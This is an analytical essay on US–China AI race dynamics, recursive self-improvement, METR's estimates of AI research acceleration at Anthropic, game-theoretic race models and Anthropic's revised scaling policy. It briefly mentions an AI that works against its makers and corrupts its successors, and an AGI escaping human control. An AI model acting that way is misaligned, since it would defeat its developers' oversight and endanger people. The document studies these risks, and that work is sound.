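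Chinese companies now discuss recursive self-improvement openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November post on LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The writer has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. The difference matters because most arguments that the winner would dominate the world rely on AI far beyond human level. A company that expects AGI to be a very good product still has an ordinary commercial reason to hurry.

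The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in mid-November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may represent only the journal's opinion, and it does not call for a slowdown.

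These statements weaken the argument that China isn't racing because its leaders don't take superintelligence seriously enough to want it. But a government that starts to believe in superintelligence may try to build it first, or may decide that nobody should build it yet. *Qiushi*'s warning is about losing control of AI, which would endanger the winner of a race too. Days after it appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, which suggests worry at least as much as ambition.

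### Could China be racing in secret?

Sceptics object that public statements prove almost nothing, because a government with a secret AGI programme would make the same speeches about cooperation. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its biological weapons programme. If China's leaders have decided to race, they may have done so recently, perhaps in response to American talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI, and outsiders might not know for years.

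How much the lack of evidence should reassure anyone depends on how hard such a programme would be to hide. Suppose someone starts by giving a secret Chinese programme a 30% chance, and thinks that a real one would have a 60% chance of leaving visible signs. If no signs appear, the probability falls to

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7),

or about 15%. If a real programme had only a 20% chance of leaving signs, the probability would fall only to 26%.

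A Chinese programme that followed the American method would be fairly hard to hide because it would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Since China is short of advanced chips, the government would probably have to take them from companies, whose new models would then arrive late or stop improving. Leading researchers might stop publishing, the sign Rudolf Peierls looked for in German physics journals during the Second World War. A small team looking for a cheaper method would be much easier to hide, and so would a company that did secret work for the state alongside its public models. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2025 and early 2026, but only weakly against a modest secret effort.

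### How talk of a race can start one

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Thompson describes the American reasoning as being that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. If officials in Beijing reason the same way about America, the two countries could race even if neither wants AGI very much.

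Race talk can also weaken the people who might prevent a race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. In Washington, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he discussed AI cooperation with two Chinese scientists.

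Policies based on the race narrative probably do more to create a race than the narrative itself. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect", in which the United States uses harsher measures to hold back Chinese AI and a cornered China responds by seeking leverage, possibly over Taiwan. According to Phenomenal World, the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. So US attempts to win a race that China had not entered may have helped prepare China to compete.

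So far, American talk of an AI race has been slow to draw China into one. Americans have talked about such a race since 2017, but eight years later China's main AI plan still did not mention AGI. Chinese leaders may discount the talk as salesmanship, as the intelligence official did with Altman's. An American Manhattan Project for AGI would be much harder to discount. Sergei Korolev won money for a Soviet Moon landing by pointing to Kennedy's programme, and a Chinese laboratory seeking state money for AGI could point to the American project in the same way.

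## Does AI that improves AI make a race unavoidable?

Recursive self-improvement gives developers a stronger reason to race, but it doesn't force them to. It could turn a lead of a few months, which matters fairly little today, into a large gap in capability. It would probably also make it harder for the leader to stay in control. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research in at least one leading company, but people still steered the work and could set its pace.

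### How the loop works

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop in which AI improves only software from loops in which it also improves the design or manufacture of chips. A single company could run the software loop in data centres it already has, so an intelligence explosion driven only by software would tend to concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that also depended on making chips would start more gradually and spread the gains across many countries and industries.

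In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the software loop into steps. A more capable model can do more research, but that work adds to research effort only when combined with enough computing power for experiments. The extra effort then has to produce a more capable model, which starts the next round.

Experiments are an obvious place for the loop to stall. Each idea for a better training method needs testing, which may occupy thousands of chips for days. If AI proposes ten times as many ideas, the supply of chips doesn't grow to match. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, ten times the labour with the same chips speeds up discovery by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times.

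Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a formula that economists use for this. Let A be the efficiency of AI researchers, or how much research they can do with a fixed stock of chips. Then A grows at the rate

k × A^(1 + λ − β),

where k is a constant, λ is smaller when researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth feeds on itself if λ is larger than β and loses pace if β is larger. Suppose λ is 0.5. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. If β is 0.7, each takes 15% longer.

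If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 13% less time, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Ord thinks such growth is harder to achieve than these formulas imply, because real AI improves in steps. Researchers have to build a system before it can help with the next one, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Growth can approach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. AI may be able to rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

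Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up while AI took over more of the research, continue at a fast but steady rate once the time needed to develop each new generation of AI could not get any shorter, and finally level off. This is only slightly reassuring, because if AI made research ten times faster and the pace never increased again, developers would still make a decade of progress every year.

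### What a three-month lead would be worth

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. If the follower reaches each level of capability three months after the leader, and capability doubles every D months, the leader is always 2^(3/D) times as capable, so the gap is wider when doubling is faster.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to a rival three months behind | Lead needed to be eight times as capable |
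|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 36 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.78 times | 10.8 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3 months |

The middle row matches a recent measurement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks were in software.

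The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows only while the doubling time is falling. If capability kept doubling every 3.6 months, a leader three months ahead would remain 1.78 times as capable as the follower. If the leader hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it three months later and the gap would close. A leader who wanted to dominate the follower would have to do so before the gap closed.

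The lead may not stay at three months, however. A developer whose private AI doubles the speed of its progress gains a month every month on rivals without such help. If it sells that AI, it gives some of the advantage away. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Rivals who can use a new model may get similar help, so a company that cared only about its lead would keep its best models private and give up the income.

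A figure like "eight times as capable" depends on the choice of scale, and Ord points out that researchers have not agreed on one, so it doesn't mean a developer is eight times as powerful. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

A large ratio between two AIs can make only a small practical difference. For example, an AI that makes a task-ruining mistake once every 1,000 hours on average will complete 99% of ten-hour tasks, and one that fails eight times as often will still complete 92%. That difference would not let one country conquer another, though it could matter a great deal in running a power station.

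If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with an eightfold lead is about 11 months ahead. Being that far behind may lose a company its customers, but it doesn't prevent a nuclear power from retaliating.

### Could the leader dominate everyone else?

People who expect a decisive strategic advantage usually have a much larger gap in mind, one that might allow new kinds of capability. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would undermine nuclear deterrence. In a 2023 survey they cite, more than half of the participating AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

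But progress may be too gradual for one developer to get so far ahead. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which it can often get through ordinary paid access. They accept that better algorithms might escape these diminishing returns. Each generation of AI could then find the next improvement quickly enough to give its developer a large lead.

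Theft is harder to prevent than copying through paid access, because a company can't stop it by refusing to sell. Security experts have proposed five levels of protection for AI models, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that companies were generally thought to be at levels two to three and were very unlikely to reach the top two within months. They acknowledged that AI might help companies improve their defences.

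Even successful theft would protect a follower less if progress became very fast. Suppose a rival steals every new model but takes three months to get it running and learn to improve it. If AI capability doubled every 3.6 months, the leader's AI would be at most 1.78 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubled every month, the leader's AI would be eight times as capable. The rival would also still need enough chips to run the stolen models.

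A rival that could not keep up might try to stop the leader instead. Cyberattacks or missiles could halt work in a data centre almost at once, and a government that expected to lose its independence would have a strong reason to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat alone might restrain a leader. But a leader that expected sabotage might hurry its work or hide it.

Manufacturing also limits a leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judged from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. If turning a superior design into a superior army takes two years, a rival three months behind can start building the same design only three months after the leader, no matter how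 many times more capable the leader's AI was at the time. The leader might have a better design by then, but it would have to build that too. This argument applies less to cyberattacks, which don't need factories.

These obstacles tend to succeed or fail together. If gradual progress, theft or sabotage, and slow manufacturing each had an independent 50% chance of stopping the leader, it would get past all three only one time in eight. But an explosion too fast for progress to be gradual would also make stolen models outdated, and might help the leader defend its data centres and automate its factories. In the extreme case where one fast explosion would overcome every obstacle, the leader's chance of getting past all three would be close to 50%. A long list of obstacles therefore does not show that a decisive advantage is very unlikely.

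Loss of control, by contrast, becomes more likely the faster the intelligence explosion is. A country gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI only if people in that country control the AI. Ord notes that when each system builds the next, one that works against its makers could corrupt all of its successors. The fast explosion that would put the leader's AI furthest ahead would also give the leader the least time to check what that AI is doing. Winning is therefore worth less than the gap in capability suggests. How much less depends on the chance of losing control, and estimates of that chance vary widely.

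### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of progress towards automated research. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it gives skilled people and AI systems the same self-contained tasks, then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models, using new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

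The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The value of a lead depends on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

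Time horizons are weaker evidence of whether AI could run a laboratory. The people METR tests resemble new recruits who don't know the project, and real research has few tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

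Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same unevenness. Progress sped up on three of its measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by trial and error. Ord adds that an AI that completed every task in the test could have an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

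METR studied the loop more directly by spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and hiring, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

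METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. But METR saw that evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own announcement.

If METR is right, AI must be making individual researchers far more productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times as much research labour. Part of progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up, and they also have to wait for experiments and deal with harder problems. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a twelvefold gain.

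Researchers disagree about what happens next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR found no clear bottleneck and suggests that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but considers an explosion after that "far from inevitable". Progress at Anthropic doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, and Davidson thinks this disproves the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow self-improvement later.

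The latest models still don't seem able to do AI research alone. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI found that its own models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original tests, according to Newsroom America.

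This evidence suggests that AI makes human researchers much faster, especially on tasks with checkable answers, but can't yet replace them. It doesn't settle whether an explosion is coming, because, as Ord shows, growth measured over a limited period can't confirm one or rule it out. Later steps could be much easier or harder than earlier ones. Developers will therefore have to choose a pace before they know how large the prize or the danger is.

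### Who sets the pace

A developer decides how many chips its AI systems may use for research, which experiments need a person's approval and when a new model may help to build the next one. It could also limit how much capability may increase per month, or pause at certain levels of capability, two of the restrictions Ord lists. A company without rivals would still want AI to do research, because that would be cheaper and improve its products. But it would lose little by spending a few more months on tests.

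When a rival is close behind, a developer that delays alone as a precaution is set back more as AI speeds up its own improvement. Suppose two developers are equally capable, and only one waits two months. If capability doubles every 12 months, the one that kept going becomes 1.12 times as capable as the one that waited. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio is 1.47, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 4.

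If both wait, neither falls behind. Waiting periods between models, which some people in the industry now propose, would also set a minimum time between generations. By Ord's argument, that would rule out the most explosive kinds of growth, though any single step could still be large. A two-month wait would lengthen a six-month cycle by a third but triple a one-month cycle, so it would slow developers most when AI was improving fastest.

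Whether developers would want such an agreement depends on how the loop changes the stakes. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90, both sides had reason to hold back together if the risk of catastrophe was above 10%. If recursive self-improvement doubles what they stand to win or lose from the race, that threshold rises to about 18%. If the risk stays at 12%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma and each side races. If the faster pace also raises the risk from 12% to 20%, the game remains a stag hunt, but each side has to be 89% sure the other will hold back, up from 81%.

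Developers will struggle to reach that kind of confidence, because much of the loop runs inside data centres that look the same from outside whatever they are doing. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce an estimate with a wide range. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its rivals know less than METR and have to guess how fast Anthropic is moving. If they guess too high, as American experts did about the number of Soviet missiles, they may rush to close a gap that doesn't exist.

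## What does racing do to safety?

Racing usually makes AI development less safe, because precautions take time that competitors want to save. The danger is greatest when rivals are close together and each strongly fears the other winning. Theory and a large study of biologists support this, but there is less direct evidence from AI companies, and it is more mixed.

### How much safety a lead can buy

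Armstrong and colleagues modelled how many precautions a team would take if skipping them helped it to finish first. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't care which of them succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

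Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Winning that way is worth almost s − d to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore undercuts the leader if

s − d > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to undercut it, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1.

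With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when e is 1, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If dropping every precaution would save a team ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. If the lead shrank to one month, the chance of disaster would be 90% when e is 1 and 80% when e is 0.5.

Both teams would often gain from an agreement. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.6 and the second team 0.3. If the second team could credibly promise not to undercut, the leader would choose complete safety, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

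These chances of disaster are so high partly because, in the model, dropping every precaution makes disaster certain. If it carried only a 20% risk, by the same reasoning a leader 0.3 ahead would still choose a safety level of 0.3 when e is 1, and the chance of disaster would be 14%. Lowering e to 0.5 would not reduce that chance. The leader could choose complete safety without being undercut only if e were 0.06 or less, because a second team that risks little by dropping precautions will undercut even a rival it only mildly dislikes. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. That advice works best among teams that think the danger is large.

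### Crowds, secrets and luck

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. If the maximum is 1, the leader is ahead by a third on average when there are two teams, but by only a sixth when there are five. A higher maximum makes capability matter more compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

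| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams can make a race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and they rarely win a crowded contest. With a maximum capability of 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

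The paper's table only partly supports the claim in its abstract that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In every row, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. But in the third row, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

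Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In the original model the highest score always wins, even by a tiny margin. In theirs, which has two states, a score that is higher by g wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × g)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If g is 0.3, the team with the higher score wins 57% of the time when m is 1, 86% when m is 6 and almost always when m is very large. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory.

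Luck also changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax and those that are close together rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is larger unless small advantages are very decisive, so openness is usually safer than each side knowing only its own strength. In the case they plot, openness becomes the more dangerous condition when m is about 6. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States learned that it was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower hurried a satellite programme to which he had given low priority. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

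How fast AI improves itself therefore affects whether AI companies should reveal how capable their unreleased models are. Publishing may calm companies that are behind if a three-month lead gives little advantage, but if recursive self-improvement makes that lead decisive, news that a rival is close could make everyone more reckless. Secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

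In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests are dangerous. This is closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at once. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, because the other may cause the disaster anyway. If enmity is at its maximum, neither side knows its own capability, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both choose half the level of safety they otherwise would.

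A long lead may not make a race safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when a state will use a technology before learning how to limit its risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. In a bitter rivalry, the leader's own restraint is not enough, because the rival that is behind may take the risk.

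### What happens when biologists hurry

Scientists race to publish first so often that economists can measure how racing affects their work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. The archive records objective measures of how well each team did its experiment, such as the finest detail the data can resolve, so the quality of the work can be judged separately from the importance of the protein.

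Hill and Stein estimated how tempting each project was by predicting how many citations the structure would earn. They based the prediction on facts that scientists knew before they started, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. In a sample of about 20,000 structures, projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, in about a tenth less time, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move an average structure roughly into the bottom quarter.

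Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecules, in case important proteins are harder to study, made little difference. Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply with importance for these groups, whereas it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty were the whole explanation. In a separate survey, the economists randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields believed they faced. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

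The loss of quality is better established than the gain in speed. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the time saved shrank to about six weeks, a difference that could be due to chance.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to do a new experiment. This typically cost $120,000, more than it would have cost the first team to take its time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

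Much of AI development resembles this. A company that releases a model with poor safeguards can often repair them later, though the company and its users may suffer some harm first. But nobody could try again if an AGI escaped human control, so the study's most reassuring finding doesn't apply to the worst risk. The study also can't show how large the effect would be in AI. Biologists who rush lose some accuracy but face little danger, whereas AI developers who believed their own lives were at stake might be more careful.

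### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what other developers did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

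In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it relaxed its promise in expectation of careless rivals.

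When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. Its example was security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report calls "currently not possible".

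Two of the new commitments require Anthropic to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, such as those that could replace all its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
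| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival is close and careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover |

The first promise follows the same logic as the Armstrong model, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety and can't do so once the lead is gone. Anthropic promises least in the third situation, which is the most dangerous one in that model.

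*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped shape the original policy, defends the revision. The writer wants people to judge each change on its merits rather than assume that any change is bad. This is reasonable because a promise that a company can't keep protects nobody. But the revision also shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it looks burdensome.

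A company that loosens a safety rule is not necessarily racing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying that the dangers the safeguards addressed did not warrant it. In October 2024 it had begun allowing six months of improvements between full assessments of a model instead of three, after finding that the shorter interval pushed its teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

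The clearest evidence that speed weakens testing again comes from biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This can happen even if no developer shortens a test. If a trial takes a year and a new model arrives every four months, the results describe a model the company has already replaced.

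Competition can also improve safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first, though that doesn't prove that recruitment was the cause. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is "very real". He also accepts that a leading company has more influence over others but speeds up the field.

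This mechanism works best for precautions that outsiders can see and that cost little. For example, Anthropic promises in its own policy to make a significant effort to match a rival's much better safeguard if it can do so for about the same cost or less, but not necessarily to delay anything. An extra two months of internal testing is expensive and hard for customers or recruits to notice, so competition gives companies little reason to copy it.

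Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026, after the revision, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up. This counts against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. But a company that holds back a finished model mainly gives up sales and can still use the model itself, so the pause is weaker evidence that a company would give up its lead in research.

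### A limit that capability must not pass

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple picture of what a developer needs to stay safe. The "safety range" is the highest level of capability that the developer can handle safely, and the "capability frontier" is the highest level it has built or deployed. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays below the safety range. Safety research raises the safety range, ordinary AI research raises the frontier, and risk evaluation tracks the distance between them.

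Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier is at 100 and rises by 10 a month, while the limit is at 130 and rises by 5. They meet after six months, or after two if racing doubles the speed of the frontier. A developer that can restrain itself then slows to 5 a month and stays safe, but one that can't is 5 points past its limit a month later, or 15 if it is racing.

A race undermines the safety research that its supporters rely on to make it safe, because much of that research is of little use if developers can't stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a large part of AI safety research tries to find out whether models are dangerous, by testing for harmful abilities, searching for hidden goals and forecasting progress. This work protects people only if someone will hold a model back when the results are bad. Methods for safely using an AI that nobody fully trusts also depend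 on someone holding models back, because most of the researchers who develop these methods accept that they work only up to some level of capability.

In practice, developers can't measure the distance precisely. If an estimate could be wrong by 20 points, a cautious developer in the example should slow down when the distance appears to be 20 points. That happens after two months at the ordinary pace, but after about three weeks in a race.

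Anthropic's experience suggests that the uncertainty is large. Its policy sets a threshold for AI research, which is met if automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the speed of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model did not meet this threshold. The next day, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had also admitted to investors that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

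Outside evaluators were no more certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner reports that Anthropic publicly estimated a less than twofold acceleration for that time, while METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

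The threshold is an early warning rather than the limit of safety, and METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But a developer that can't tell for four months whether it has crossed the threshold needs a wide safety margin, and if it has a close rival, it risks falling behind by keeping one.

### Does slower progress mean more safety work?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing reduces how much safety work gets done before AI reaches any given level of capability. If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level before better ones replace them. The argument holds even if safety researchers need the most capable models to make progress, since a slower pace gives them longer with each one.

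The argument assumes that the amount of safety work done each month stays the same, but it may change. Suppose a laboratory has 900 people improving capability and 100 working on safety, and that the speed of progress is proportional to the number working on capability.

| What the laboratory does | Time to reach the next level | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present staff | 12 months | 100 person-years |
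| Doubles only its capability staff | 6 months | 50 person-years |
| Doubles both | 6 months | 100 person-years |
| Moves 50 people from safety to capability | 11.4 months | 47 person-years |
| Moves 100 people from capability to safety | 13.5 months | 225 person-years |

In this example, the amount of safety work done before the laboratory reaches each level depends on the ratio of safety staff to capability staff, not on speed itself. A laboratory that moves half its safety staff to capability reaches the next level less than three weeks sooner and loses more than half its safety work. A laboratory that moves 100 people from capability to safety more than doubles its safety work and reaches the next level six weeks later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to shift effort away from safety. If they are right, this shift could do more harm than the faster pace.

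Speed still matters for work that people can't divide up. A laboratory trial that takes eight months won't finish in six no matter how many people work on it. Even when people can share the work, doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the rate of progress. If it makes safety research only 1.4 times as fast, the work in the third row of the table is equivalent to 70 person-years instead of 100.

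Much of what would make AGI safer happens outside laboratories and is even harder to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's examples are keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it and reaching an agreement that removes the loser's reason to start a war. Democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and institutions need time to adapt. A race also encourages secrecy, which deprives the public of information it needs for that debate. Hiring more safety researchers won't keep a law up to date if AI goes through three generations while the legislature considers the bill.

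How a developer slows down also matters. If it halves the computing power for all its research, safety experiments take longer too, and it may reach the next level of capability having done no more of them than if it hadn't slowed down. Pausing training while the safety teams keep their chips would allow more safety work at the current level. But the benefit could disappear if the developer spent the pause preparing to move faster afterwards, because researchers would then have less time with the later, more dangerous models.

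## Is racing the best response to a rival who may race?

Racing to AGI makes sense if a rival will race no matter what, if losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and if a second racer adds little danger. Most of the other reasons people give for racing support something weaker, such as keeping a lead, building AGI fairly soon, or having careful developers near the front.

### Keeping authoritarian states from being first

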